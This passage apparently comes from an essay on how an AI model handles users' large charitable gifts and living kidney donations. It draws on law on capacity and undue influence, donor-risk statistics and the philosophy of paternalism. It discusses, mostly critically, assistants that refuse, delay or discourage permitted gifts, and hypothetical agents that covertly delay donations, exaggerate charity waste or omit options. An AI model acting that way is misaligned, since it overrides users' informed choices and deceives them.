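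Some evidence links generosity with early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Weissberger and colleagues (2022) asked 67 older adults without dementia to divide $10 between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Those who gave away more did worse, on average, on memory and word tests that are sensitive to early Alzheimer's. This is a correlation in a small group, and it involves only a few dollars. An assistant that treated an older donor as a possible dementia patient on this basis would be wrong nearly every time. If the donor shows other signs of dementia, the assistant should suggest a medical appointment, which might also find a treatable cause such as a thyroid problem.

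Scrupulosity is a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which the obsessions concern sin or moral failure. A scrupulous donor may give because she cannot bear the thought that keeping £50 makes her a murderer. The relief lasts an hour, and then she wonders whether she should have given £100. Singer's argument about the drowning child can be dangerous for someone in this state, because it puts no obvious limit on what she owes.

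Guilt is weak evidence of a mistake by itself, since plenty of healthy people give partly out of guilt. Better evidence is that giving never settles the user's doubts about herself. For example, she asks the assistant every evening whether she is a bad person, confesses trivial purchases, and cannot name an amount that would be enough. The woman with £40,000 is different because she has named an amount and means to stop there.

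A kind assistant can easily make scrupulosity worse. Repeated reassurance brings brief relief but strengthens the compulsion to ask again, so therapists who treat the disorder help patients resist seeking it. Debating the ethics of global poverty with a scrupulous user for the tenth time has much the same effect. The assistant would do better to say that the pattern resembles a treatable condition, mention that the usual therapy is called exposure and response prevention, and decline to keep judging whether the user is a good person.

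### Pressure from other people

A healthy, well-informed donor may still be carrying out someone else's decision. The law distinguishes coercion, which works through threats, from undue influence, in which someone abuses a person's trust or dependence. English judges developed much of the law on undue influence in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a case about religious giving. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood that cared for the poor, took a vow of poverty and gave the superior most of her fortune. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. After leaving, she sued for what remained of the money. The Court of Appeal thought she could have recovered it because of the superior's influence, but most of the judges held that she had waited too long to claim.

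Lord Justice Lindley thought it was the court's business to protect people from being victimised by others, but not from their own folly. In modern English law, a court presumes undue influence if the giver placed trust and confidence in the recipient and the gift is too large for ordinary motives to explain. The recipient can rebut the presumption by showing that the giver decided freely, usually with evidence of independent advice. A £20,000 gift to a malaria charity that the woman found for herself raises no presumption, despite its size, because she had no relationship of trust with the charity.

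An assistant might notice that every reason the user gives comes from someone else ("he says a real Christian would"), or that someone has told her to keep the payment secret from her family. These signs of pressure are only moderately reliable, because friends, clergy and fundraisers often persuade people honestly, and some donors keep gifts secret out of modesty. Complaints about fundraisers suggest that heavy pressure is uncommon, or at least that people seldom report it. Civil Society's *Misleading information tops Fundraising Regulator's list of complaints* (2026) gives 32 concerns about pressure to donate in a year when the regulator received 1,005 cases.

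When someone is pressuring a user to give, the best correction is time away from that person and a conversation with somebody who gains nothing from the gift. An assistant can ask the user what she would do if nobody would ever find out. If there are signs of threats, it should be more careful, because the person making them may read the conversation or be typing the messages. It can still give helpline details, but should not urge her to confront anyone.

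### Temporary holds and trusted contacts

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms, lets them temporarily hold a suspect payment or securities transaction under Rule 2165. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whom the firm reasonably believes to have an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. As set out in FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022), the firm must reasonably believe that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so, or will try to. Exploitation means roughly that another person wrongfully takes the customer's money, or gains control of it by deception, intimidation or undue influence. A firm can't use the rule merely because it thinks a customer is giving away too much.

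The firm must tell the account holders within two business days, leaving out anyone it suspects, and start an internal review. A hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has reported the matter to the authorities, for a total of 55 business days, or eleven weeks. It must also try to tell the customer's trusted contact. Under Rule 4512, firms make reasonable efforts to get a trusted contact's name when a customer opens an account, though the customer can refuse. The firm can ask the contact about the customer's health or possible exploitation, but the role itself gives the contact no power over the account.

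These rules may soon change. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (January 2026) sought comments on revising both rules and adding Rule 2166. In August, FINRA filed a version with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, that would let firms delay a customer's payment for up to 10 business days, whatever the customer's age, if they reasonably suspect fraud. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* quotes an industry critic, Chris Iacovella, who supports intervention when there are red flags but objects to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong. British banks have a narrower power to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the payer.

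An AI agent with access to a bank account could copy several features of these procedures. It could require evidence that a third party is acting wrongfully, tell the user about the delay, and set an end date for it. But a broker also has staff who can investigate during the hold. If an agent waits and nobody finds out anything, the user is no better informed when the delay ends.

### English law on capacity and gifts

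When the worry is illness and not fraud, the main statute in England and Wales is the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Under section 1, decision-makers must assume that an adult has capacity unless someone shows that she lacks it, and they may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. She lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. A person in a manic state might understand every fact about a gift and still be unable to weigh the risk of poverty. Scrupulosity seldom removes capacity, so a scrupulous donor will usually have the legal right to make a gift that she would be better off not making.

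How much a donor must understand depends on the gift. In *Re Beaney* (1978), a woman with advanced dementia had transferred her house, her only valuable asset, to one of her three children. The judge set the transfer aside. He held that a trivial gift requires little understanding, but that a person who gives away her only valuable asset must understand as much as someone making a will, including the claims others have on her. By this test, a £20,000 gift requires more understanding than a £20 one, but a healthy adult can easily meet the requirement.

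If someone does lack capacity, others must decide in her best interests. Section 4 requires them to consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and anything else she would probably take into account if she could. In *Re G (TJ)* (2010), Mr Justice Morgan approved payments from an elderly woman's funds to support her adult daughter because he concluded that the mother would have wanted to provide for her. He held that a person's best interests go beyond self-interest, and that altruistic wishes can count even when fulfilling them brings her no benefit.

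A later judge applied similar reasoning to strangers' interests. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Sergei and Yulia Skripal were unconscious in hospital, and international inspectors wanted samples of their blood. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Skripal*, Mr Justice Williams allowed the inspectors to take the samples, partly because most reasonable citizens would want such a crime investigated and nothing suggested that the Skripals would feel differently.

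The Act sets stricter limits on gifts that other people make on someone's behalf. An attorney who manages a person's money can give to a charity that she supported or might have supported, provided the amount is reasonable for her estate, but needs the Court of Protection's approval for anything larger. These limits make sense because an attorney may misjudge her wishes or invent them. An assistant that questions a capable adult's gift purely because it does not benefit her uses a narrower idea of her interests than English judges use for people who cannot decide for themselves.

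### When someone else pays

Suppose the woman has two young children and the £40,000 is all the family has. She is well, she has checked the charity, nobody is pressing her, and she knows how long £20,000 would last. She isn't making any of the errors above. The objection is that her children would also have less to live on, and they haven't agreed to that.

The objection to a mother giving away money her two children need, in order to save five distant children, is that she owes her own children something. It would be wrong to call her gift a mistake about her own interests or aims, since she may consistently value the distant children's lives more than her own children's comfort. Even an impartialist may approve, because five lives outweigh a few lean months for two children. But people may sacrifice their own interests because those interests are theirs to give up, as a lender can forgive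 a debt. The mother can give up her own security, but not her children's claim to food and a home.

Other people's claims on a donor's money vary in strength. If half the savings belong to her husband, she has no right to give away his half without his agreement. Young children have a strong claim to support, but not to every pound their parents could spend on them. An adult child's hope of inheriting is a weaker claim still. In *Ilott v The Blue Cross* (2017), a mother had left most of her estate of about £486,000 to animal charities and nothing to her estranged daughter, who lived on a low income. The Supreme Court restored an award of £50,000 to the daughter and left most of the estate with the charities.

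If the employee reports the falsified safety records, his family will lose his salary, but if he keeps quiet, other families will go on facing a danger they don't know about. An adviser who mentions only his children leaves out the danger to those families, which is just as much a part of the moral problem.

Users usually make it plain when other people have a stake, for example by mentioning "our savings", a joint account or school fees. These details show that someone else may bear the cost, but not that the user has ignored that person. An assistant can ask whether the children's needs are covered and whether a co-owner has agreed. It should be wary of asking whether a woman's husband approves when the money is hers alone, because in a controlling marriage that question would give him a veto he has no right to.

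## Living kidney donation as a test case

An assistant that suspects an error behind a generous request is doing what transplant doctors once did routinely. In 1970, almost any transplant centre would have turned away someone offering a kidney to a stranger without examining them. Fellner and Schwartz (1971), in *Altruism in Disrepute*, reported that doctors suspected such volunteers of mental illness or emotional instability. Doctors distrusted relatives too, because the family might be pressing them to donate. With both groups under suspicion, it is hard to see who could have convinced doctors that they were simply being generous.

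The public was less suspicious. Fellner and Schwartz reported that many people, especially the young and well educated, thought it reasonable to give a kidney to a stranger and might volunteer themselves. *The Living Anonymous Kidney Donor* (Henderson, Landolt and colleagues, 2003) puts the share of survey respondents who would consider it at 11% to 54%. A survey answer commits no one to donating, and only a tiny fraction ever do, but ordinary people clearly didn't see the idea as a symptom. Fellner and Schwartz were not campaigning for living donation. They thought better drugs and more kidneys from the dead might make the living donor unnecessary, and wrote that "we shall be happy to see him go".

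### How doctors changed their minds

Doctors call a kidney donation non-directed when it has no named recipient. In the early 1990s, the American physician Aaron Spital asked transplant centres whose kidneys they would accept. Spital's *Unrelated Living Kidney Donors* reports that, of the 127 centres that replied, 88% would accept a spouse, 63% would accept a friend, and 15% would consider a stranger, though few went further than considering it. According to Arthur Matas, the surgeon who ran the University of Minnesota's non-directed donor programme, no hospital in the country would take such donors when the programme started in the late 1990s (MPR News, *U of M program taps new kidney donors*, 2007).

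By 2014, non-directed donors accounted for 184 of the 5,536 living kidney donations in the United States, according to *Living Non-Directed Organ Donation* (2015), an ethics paper from HRSA, the US government agency that oversees transplantation. The paper adds that the volunteers themselves, not hospitals or patients, pushed for these donors to be accepted. *Ethical Issues in Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* reports that Italy's National Bioethics Committee now calls the act supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. By contrast, Poland had not legalised donation to strangers at the time of the survey of dialysis staff reported in *Willingness to Become a Living Kidney Donor to a Stranger*.

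Many of the reasons doctors became more willing to accept unrelated donors had nothing to do with the donors' psychology. Kidneys from spouses and friends worked well, so the lack of a genetic tie was no longer a medical objection, and waiting lists kept growing. *The nondirected live-kidney donor* (Adams, Cohen and colleagues, 2002) sets out guidelines from a national conference in Boston. It reports that the need for organs was driving doctors' willingness, and that nobody yet knew how donation affected nondirected donors psychologically.

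Most of the evidence about the donors came later. *Evolution of a nondirected kidney donor program* (2003), Minnesota's account of its first six years, says most volunteers decided deliberately rather than impulsively and had read up on donation before calling. HRSA cites a Dutch study in which people offering a kidney to a stranger failed psychological screening no more often than people donating to someone they knew, and had better mental health scores than the general population. The doctors of 1971 had no such evidence either way, and could not have gathered any while turning every volunteer away.

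### What the donor risks

Few donors die from the operation. *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors* (Massie et al., 2024) reports 36 deaths within 90 days among 164,593 American donors between 1993 and 2022. From 2013 to 2022, 5 of 58,656 donors died, or 0.9 per 10,000. Over the whole period, the rate was 4 per 10,000 for men and 1 per 10,000 for women. It was also higher for donors with a history of high blood pressure, at 7.5 per 10,000 compared with 1.4 for those without, though only three donors with that history died.

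Complications are much more common. *Increasing the Supply of Kidneys for Transplantation* cites a study of 3,074 donors in which 4.2% had a major complication, such as a blood clot in the lung, and 6.4% a minor one. Donors usually leave hospital after two or three days and return to normal life within three to six weeks, according to *Evaluating Risk in Kidney Living Donors*.

The main long-term risk is kidney failure. *Risk of End-Stage Renal Disease Following Live Kidney Donation* (Muzaale, Massie and colleagues, 2014) compared 96,217 American donors with people from a national health survey who were healthy enough to donate but hadn't. It estimates that 90 of every 10,000 donors develop kidney failure by the age of 80, compared with 14 of every 10,000 similar non-donors. Donation therefore adds about 76 cases per 10,000 donors, or one for every 130. The rate in the general population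 is 326 per 10,000, but that includes people too ill to donate, so it is a poor estimate of the man's risk if he keeps his kidney.

Three national studies add figures from outside the United States, but none includes a group of comparable non-donors. They are *Kidney Failure After Living Kidney Donation in Australia* (Wyld and Wyburn, 2026), *Long Term Outcomes in Living Kidney Donors Over 30 Years* (Krättli, Buess and colleagues, 2026), which covers Switzerland, and *Risk of dialysis initiation within 20 years after living kidney donation* (Torigoe, Tsuyuki and colleagues, 2026), which covers Japan.

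| Study | Donors | Kidney failure among donors | Among comparable non-donors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muzaale and colleagues, US | 96,217 | 31 per 10,000 within 15 years, 90 per 10,000 by age 80 | 4 and 14 per 10,000 |
| Wyld and Wyburn, Australia | 5,291 | 3 people, all more than 10 years after donating | Not measured |
| Krättli and colleagues, Switzerland | 1,863 | 3 people, 20 to 24 years after donating | Not measured |
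| Torigoe and colleagues, Japan | 32,015 | About 110 per 10,000 on dialysis within 20 years, with a plausible range of 50 to 200 | Not measured |

Japan's figure is high partly because half of its donors are 60 or older. The low numbers from Australia and Switzerland are encouraging, but half of the donors in each study had been followed for less than about twelve years, and kidney failure often comes later. More than half of the Japanese cases of kidney failure with a known date began over 20 years after the donation.

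The American lifetime estimate also has weaknesses. Muzaale and colleagues followed nobody for more than 15 years, so they estimated lifetime risk by combining data from donors of different ages. Their figures for healthy non-donors are based on only 17 people who developed kidney failure. Among the 99 donors who developed it, 83 were blood relatives of their recipients and may have shared an inherited risk. People who donate to strangers may therefore face a lower risk, though the difference between related and unrelated donors was not statistically significant.

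An assistant could truthfully tell the man that donating makes kidney failure more than six times as likely, or that it adds less than one percentage point to his lifetime risk. The first statement alone would probably frighten him more than the facts justify. Mamode, Van Assche and colleagues (2022) call the focus on relative risk a common error among clinicians in *Donor Autonomy and Self-Sacrifice in Living Organ Donation*. The clearest answer gives both absolute risks, 90 in 10,000 if he donates and 14 in 10,000 if he doesn't.

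### What the recipient gains

In 1999, Robert Wolfe and colleagues projected that Americans on the waiting list would live about ten years longer with a transplant from a deceased donor than if they stayed on dialysis. A living donor's kidney usually lasts longer than a deceased donor's, and the recipient no longer spends hours each week on a dialysis machine. A particular recipient may gain less, because he might otherwise have received another kidney a few years later. But that kidney then goes to the next patient on the list instead.

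A non-directed donor can also start a chain of transplants. Suppose a woman wants to give her husband a kidney, but their blood groups are incompatible. The non-directed donor gives a kidney to the husband, and the wife gives hers to a second patient, whose brother was also a poor match. The brother then gives to someone on the waiting list. The first donation has led to three transplants, though some of the recipients might have found another exchange without it. If the brother backs out, the chain stops early, but no patient has lost a donor because each pair receives a kidney before giving one.

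A rough calculation shows that donating requires little concern for strangers. Suppose the man expects to live another 40 years. A 4 in 10,000 chance of dying from the operation shortens his life by about six days on average. An added 76 in 10,000 chance of kidney failure shortens it by about six weeks, if failure would take fifteen years from him. Even if he counts six weeks of recovery as lost time, the total is about three months. If one recipient gains ten years, donating is worthwhile for anyone with an altruism weight above about 0.025, well below the average of about 0.11 in the experiment by Stanley and colleagues.

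Most people never donate a kidney. Some have never thought of it, many are afraid of surgery, and people usually care less about others the more distant they are. Non-directed donors, who give a kidney to a stranger, seem to be unusual in this last respect. The psychologist Abigail Marsh calls them extraordinary altruists. In a 2017 study by Marsh and her colleagues, non-directed donors and a comparison group chose between keeping money and sharing it with people who ranged from close friends and relatives to strangers. Generosity fell with distance in both groups, but much less steeply among the donors.

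In a 2014 study, Marsh's group scanned the brains of 19 such donors and 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala, a region involved in recognising fear, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the opposite pattern. The samples were small, the donors had already passed a hospital's screening, and a brain scan can't show that a decision is sound. Still, the results fit unusual concern for strangers better than they fit failed judgement.

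### How centres screen a donor

The details vary by country, but in the United States the man would go through roughly these steps:

1. Medical tests. Doctors measure his kidney function, blood pressure and blood sugar, check his urine for protein, scan his kidneys, and look for infections and cancer.
2. Psychosocial evaluation. A mental health professional or social worker asks about his psychiatric history, his reasons, who will look after him, and how he will manage without pay.
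3. Disclosure. The team explains the medical, psychological, financial and insurance risks, including the risk that some effects are still unknown. It also tells him that he may never learn who received the kidney, and checks that he has understood.
4. An independent donor advocate. Someone with no part in treating the recipient looks after the donor's interests. In Britain, an independent assessor interviews every donor, and a public regulator must approve the donation.
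5. The right to withdraw. He can change his mind at any point before surgery.

Disclosure gives the donor the information he needs and tests whether he understands it. The advocate and the right to withdraw mainly protect his freedom. HRSA notes that this freedom may be easier to establish when the donor is a stranger to the recipient, since no sick relative is waiting for the answer. Donation chains can bring the pressure back, and HRSA reports concern that some programmes have pressed donors in exchanges not to back out.

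Medical screening limits the risk a donor may take, whatever the donor wants. International guidelines, as Krättli and colleagues describe them, ask centres to judge a candidate with middling kidney function against the level of risk that the programme will accept. If a centre's limit were, hypothetically, an added lifetime risk of 1%, a candidate at 0.8% could decide for himself, but one at 1.5% could not donate there, even if he were a kidney specialist who knew the statistics.

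The psychosocial evaluation checks whether a donor is choosing freely and with sound judgement, but it also judges his motives. It can reveal that a creditor is pushing him to sell his kidney, or that he is depressed and believes his own life is worthless. Those are problems with his freedom or his judgement. But HRSA also lists a desire for recognition or attention as an unacceptable motive. A donor who hopes his neighbours will admire him may understand the risks fully and be under no pressure, and universities name buildings after donors with similar motives. Excluding him for that reason alone comes close to the old demand that a donor's motives be pure.

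### Whether donors regret it

All 23 people who donated through Minnesota's programme by late 2003 said they were glad they had. A 2015 American survey by Cheryl Jacobs and colleagues covered every kind of kidney donor. Of the 2,455 respondents, who had donated an average of 17 years earlier, 95% rated the experience good to excellent. About 9% reported at least one bad outcome, such as regret, financial hardship or psychological difficulties, and these were more common when the recipient's new kidney had failed. The Dutch study that HRSA cites found that non-directed donors had no more mental health problems after donating than matched people who hadn't donated.

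These answers come from a selected group. The Minnesota programme received 362 enquiries, but only 53 people began an evaluation. The programme accepted 24, turned down 15 for medical reasons and 8 for psychosocial ones, and 6 dropped out. The 23 contented donors are about 6% of the people who first got in touch. Jacobs and colleagues sent their questionnaire to 6,909 donors, and nearly two-thirds did not reply. Unhappy donors may have been less willing to respond. Donors also have a motive to feel good about a sacrifice they can't undo.

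So the research supports only the conclusion that people who pass a careful screening seldom regret donating. We can't infer from it whether the 8 candidates with psychosocial problems would have regretted donating. This matters for an assistant because it hears from people like the 362 before anyone has screened them.

### Whether a clinician may refuse

Suppose the man passes every check that he understands the decision and is making it freely, but his blood pressure is above the centre's limit and he still wants to donate. *Organ Donation* (2006), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, says the donation should go ahead only if the clinicians and the donor each judge the balance of risk and benefit acceptable.

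The best defence of the clinicians' veto is that a surgeon who removes a healthy kidney injures a person who gets no medical benefit from the operation. Lantos and Siegler, in *Re-Evaluating Donor Criteria*, say that people often mistake this for a problem about consent, when competent adults freely consent to sacrifices all the time. The man's consent removes one objection to the operation, but it doesn't oblige a particular surgeon to perform it. Mamode and colleagues add that a donor's death on the operating table would affect the team profoundly and could harm other patients by harming the programme.

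Mamode and colleagues also give reasons for keeping the veto narrow. Firefighters and soldiers depend on teams too, and people admire them for risking their lives. One reply is that someone oversees their risks, such as a commander who can order a retreat. A transplant team can oversee a donor's risks, but it isn't fully independent because it has its own record to protect. Mamode and colleagues therefore suggest a second opinion, or a regional or national panel for difficult cases.

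Mamode and colleagues' comparison with liver donors is harder to answer. They put the risk of death at 1 in 200 for someone who gives part of a liver and 1 in 3,000 for someone who gives a kidney, though the recent American figure for kidney donors is lower. A kidney donor at double the usual risk would face a 1 in 1,500 chance of death, less than a seventh of the risk that centres accept for liver donors. The usual explanation for accepting more risk in liver donation is that a liver patient may soon die without a transplant, whereas a kidney patient can go on dialysis. Mamode and colleagues reply that this could justify a higher risk only through its effect on the donor, who would suffer more from watching a loved one die. But that assumes only a benefit to the donor can justify a risk to the donor, which is close to rational egoism. A donor who cares about the recipient can reasonably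 accept more danger simply because the recipient has more to lose.

Refusing donors also limits what doctors can learn about the risks. Mamode and colleagues point out that there is little good data on donors with other illnesses, partly because centres usually turn them away. Doctors then keep refusing them because there is no evidence that donation is safe for them. Caution is easier to justify with young donors, and *Non-Maleficence toward Young Kidney Donors* argues for protecting them more strongly. Someone who donates at 25 may live another sixty years with one kidney, and no study has followed a large group of donors for that long.

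A surgeon may refuse because she thinks the man is making a mistake, or only because she isn't willing to harm him herself. Overriding his informed and voluntary choice for his own good is hard paternalism. If she declines to operate but tells him which other centres might, she leaves the choice with him.

Her objection to causing harm hardly applies to an assistant. An assistant that tells the man how to contact a transplant centre isn't operating on him, and several professionals will examine him before anyone does. The cap on risk doesn't apply either, because an assistant can't measure his kidney function. If it declined to help because donating was too dangerous for him, it would be guessing at something the centre will soon test, and keeping him from the people best able to refuse him as a donor.

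An assistant can more easily adopt the checks on understanding and freedom, because they need only a conversation. It can tell a prospective donor the absolute risks, ask whether he can afford six weeks away from work, and notice if he mentions that someone is paying him. But since the transplant centre will ask him the same things, the assistant has little reason to make its help depend on his answers.

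All this assumes that the screening works. If the man asks how to hide his high blood pressure from the doctors or pass off a paid donation as a gift, answering would help him get around the checks that make it safe for the assistant to help. The assistant can refuse and still help him apply honestly.

The woman with £40,000 has no equivalent of a transplant centre to assess her decision. Her bank may look for signs of fraud, but it won't ask whether she can live on what is left, so the assistant may be the only one to ask.

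## Whether questioning a sacrifice is paternalistic

If an assistant asks the woman whether she can live on what is left, it does so for her own good, and she might fairly find the question paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) gives three conditions for paternalism: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because they believe it will promote her welfare, interests or values.

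It is unclear whether a question interferes with the woman, since she can ignore it and go to the charity's website. But interference in this sense includes lying and withholding information, so an assistant that falsely told her the website was down would be acting paternalistically, even though it had only produced text.

### The unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants, and he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk that he will fall, the passer-by should only warn him, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited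 or absorbed to think properly.

A fraudulent charity is like the unsafe bridge, because the woman doesn't want to give her money to a fraudster. If the charity is real, she is still certain to lose £20,000, but she wants to give it away.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's position in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits intervention only when a person's harmful choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or when brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits intervention against informed, voluntary choices. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, where he rejected hard paternalism. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he held that a risk someone voluntarily accepts is never a good reason for a criminal ban.

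The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference by supposing that the man on the bridge speaks only Japanese, so the passer-by can't warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until she found out whether he knew about the danger. If he knew, she would have to let him cross, even if he meant to die. A hard paternalist might still stop him.

Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree, and he thinks a choice must be more voluntary when the possible harm is greater, more likely or harder to reverse. A kidney donation therefore calls for more checking than a £50 gift. But the person must be able to pass a soft paternalist's check. If nothing the woman could say about her savings would satisfy the assistant, the assistant isn't checking whether her choice is voluntary.

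Philosophers also distinguish paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. If someone jumps from a window because he expects to float to the ground, he is wrong about the facts, and a "weak" paternalist would restrain him. If he jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important, only a "strong" paternalist would restrain him. Telling the woman that a charity's low overheads don't make it effective corrects her choice of means, while telling her that she ought to care more about her own security challenges her ends.

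### Doubting someone's competence

Other philosophers think paternalism is wrong because it involves a low opinion of someone's judgement. Seana Shiffrin (2000) argued that a person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is properly his to control, because she thinks hers is better. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley 2026) discusses an example in which a woman refuses to help a friend with his carpentry because she thinks he relies too much on other people. He can still find help elsewhere, but Shiffrin counts a flat refusal as paternalistic. The woman would not be acting paternalistically if she gave him her reasons and persuaded him to do the work himself. By this standard, an assistant that refuses to help a user with a donation form for her own good treats her paternalistically, even if she could easily fill it in herself.

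Jonathan Quong gives a similar account in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He holds that an act is paternalistic if it aims to benefit someone and is motivated by a negative judgement about her ability to manage the matter well, assuming she has the relevant information. Warning a user about a fake website is not paternalistic by this definition, because even an excellent judge of charities could lack that information. Asking "Are you sure you could cope with having so little?" may be. Advice can therefore be paternalistic on Quong's account, as force can.

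Quong's account may condemn too much. A man whose brother has lost money in three bad investments will probably doubt his judgment about the fourth, and he may be right. Volberg (2015) objects in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing* that the account makes impossible demands on people if paternalism is presumptively wrong and they have a duty to reduce wrongdoing. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, defends two older objections to paternalism that Quong had found inadequate, one based on people's knowledge of their own situation and the other on their autonomy.

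The judgement-based account is more plausible if it implies that only doubts without evidence are objectionable. If a user shows signs of mania, an assistant has some reason to doubt her judgement. If its only evidence is that she wants to give away £20,000, doubting her judgement means assuming that generous people choose badly. It is unclear whether a language model has motives of the kind Shiffrin and Quong describe, but its developer does. A developer who makes the model question large gifts but not large purchases is probably making the same assumption about generous people.

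Some ways of substituting one's judgement for another person's are worse than others. Cholbi's *Identity Threat* imagines that Tina wants her sister Ursula to choose the more demanding of two universities. Tina could post Ursula's application to the easier one late, exaggerate the nightlife near the demanding one, or throw away the easier one's brochures so that Ursula never seriously considers it. Cholbi thinks Ursula has most reason to resent losing the brochures and least to resent the late application, because deciding which options to take seriously is closest to deciding what she cares about.

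An agent could do something similar to each of these by secretly delaying a donation, exaggerating how much charities waste, or leaving charity out when a user asks what she could do with an inheritance. On Cholbi's view, the omission is the worst of the three. It is also the hardest for the user to notice. However, Cholbi (2016) describes paternalism as a powerful but not necessarily decisive reason against an act.

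### When giving reasons is disrespectful

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic, though many philosophers have assumed it can't be. In his main example, Claire has a month to choose between law school and a doctorate in philosophy. Her father, Peter, doubts that she will consider everything she should, and that same evening he presents her with income statistics, job placement figures and testimonials. He is openly trying to get her to choose law, and nothing she says could change his mind.

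Tsai thinks Peter treats Claire paternalistically even if everything he tells her is true, because he distrusts her ability to gather and weigh the evidence, lets her see that distrust, and intrudes before she can work through the decision herself. An assistant could do the same to the woman if she asked for a donation link and it replied with six paragraphs on emergency funds and unemployment.

In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) disputes the example, arguing that it falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. Peter isn't reasoning with Claire as an equal, since he has ruled out learning anything from her. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that giving reasons can be disrespectful but disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. On that view, it matters a great deal whether the woman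 asked for the assistant's opinion or told it to drop the subject.

Galley accepts that Peter may be at fault, but thinks each of Tsai's conditions comes in degrees. Telling Claire a fact always involves some distrust, since anyone who trusted her to have found every relevant fact would have no reason to tell her one. If Peter thought she might have missed one article, mentioned it tentatively and listened to her answer, he would do little or nothing wrong.

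Galley also argues that keeping quiet can be paternalistic. In one example, a professor, David, meets a waitress who believes that vaccine science is a government fraud. He decides not to argue because he thinks she is incapable of following the evidence, even though he is on his way to present the same evidence in a lecture. An assistant would treat a donor much the same way if it withheld the research on effective charities because it assumed that she couldn't understand it.

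Tsai's charge doesn't apply to a single question if the assistant asks it to learn something that only the user can know. The assistant can ask "Will you need any of this money in the next year?" without implying that she hasn't thought about it, whereas "Have you really thought this through?" does imply that, and she can only answer by insisting that she has. The assistant also has to accept a clear answer. If she says she won't need the money, asking again shows that it didn't believe her, unless something else she said gives it a new reason for doubt.

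### The people who would have received the gift

The debate about paternalism mostly concerns choices that affect only the chooser. Feinberg's distinction, as *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) describes it, applies to "self-regarding" choices, but a gift is meant to affect someone else. Mill held that people are answerable to society for conduct that harms others' interests, but if the woman has no dependants, her gift helps others and harms only herself. Stopping it would deprive children of protection from malaria, whereas turning a man back from a bridge usually harms nobody else.

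Other paternalistic measures also harm third parties. A ban on making cigarettes protects smokers at the manufacturers' expense. But the manufacturers can hire lawyers and lobby against it, whereas a child in Malawi will never learn that someone in Britain considered paying for a mosquito net and decided not to. The child can't take part in the conversation, so the assistant has to consider her interests.

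Suppose an assistant discourages 30 of 1,000 donors from giving £20,000 each to a real malaria charity, and only ten of the 30 would have had good reason to regret the gift. The charity loses £600,000. At the earlier invented figure of £4,000 a life, that money would have saved 150 children, 100 of them through gifts that nobody had a good reason to stop. If we count only the donors, we miss this loss, and the assistant's advice might seem worthwhile because it protected ten people from a serious loss and left the other 20 with money they wanted to give away.

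The recipients' interests don't rule out soft paternalism. If the woman is in a manic state, the children have no claim to money that she wouldn't give when well. If the charity is fake, it has no recipients. But false alarms do more harm when real recipients also lose, so an assistant needs better evidence before it delays or discourages a gift than it would if only the donor could lose.

Concern for the recipients might seem to justify urging the woman to give £30,000 instead of £20,000. Like steering her towards a better charity, this would be moral pressure, not paternalism. In *Moral Paternalism*, Conly (2018) suggests an exception, because acting on their own moral values can be part of people's welfare. If the woman had decided to give 10% of her income but was giving 2%, pushing her to keep to her decision could be paternalistic, since it might be for her own good.

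Moral pressure needs its own justification. Mill thought people could offer each other advice and exhortation, "even obtruded", as long as each person remained the final judge of his own concerns. That supports putting an argument to the woman, but not repeating it until she gives in. An assistant loses nothing if she follows its advice, and it may not be able to tell whether she is one of the scrupulous donors such arguments can harm. The case for urging her to give more is much stronger if she has asked how much she ought to give.

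Mill was more doubtful about advisers who profit from what they encourage. He left open whether the state could restrict people who made a living by promoting gambling. A bank that earns money from deposits has an incentive to make its assistant cautious about gifts, while a fundraising platform that takes a commission has the opposite incentive. In either case, the woman would want to know who was paying for the advice.

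### Comparing gifts with other risks

Climbing Everest is far more dangerous than donating a kidney. Roughly one in a hundred climbers who have gone above base camp in recent decades has died, a rate about a hundred times the recent American death rate from kidney donation surgery. Even the donor's added lifetime risk of kidney failure, about 76 in 10,000, is lower than the climber's risk of dying on one expedition. An assistant that warns a climber once and then helps him find a guide can't consistently resist a kidney donation on the grounds that it's dangerous.

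It is fairer to compare the woman's £20,000 gift with a trip round the world than with an investment in a start-up. She might lose the money in a start-up, but she might also get it back several times over. The gift and the trip would each leave her £20,000 poorer. If an assistant would plan the trip after one remark about her savings, it needs a reason to do more to discourage the gift.

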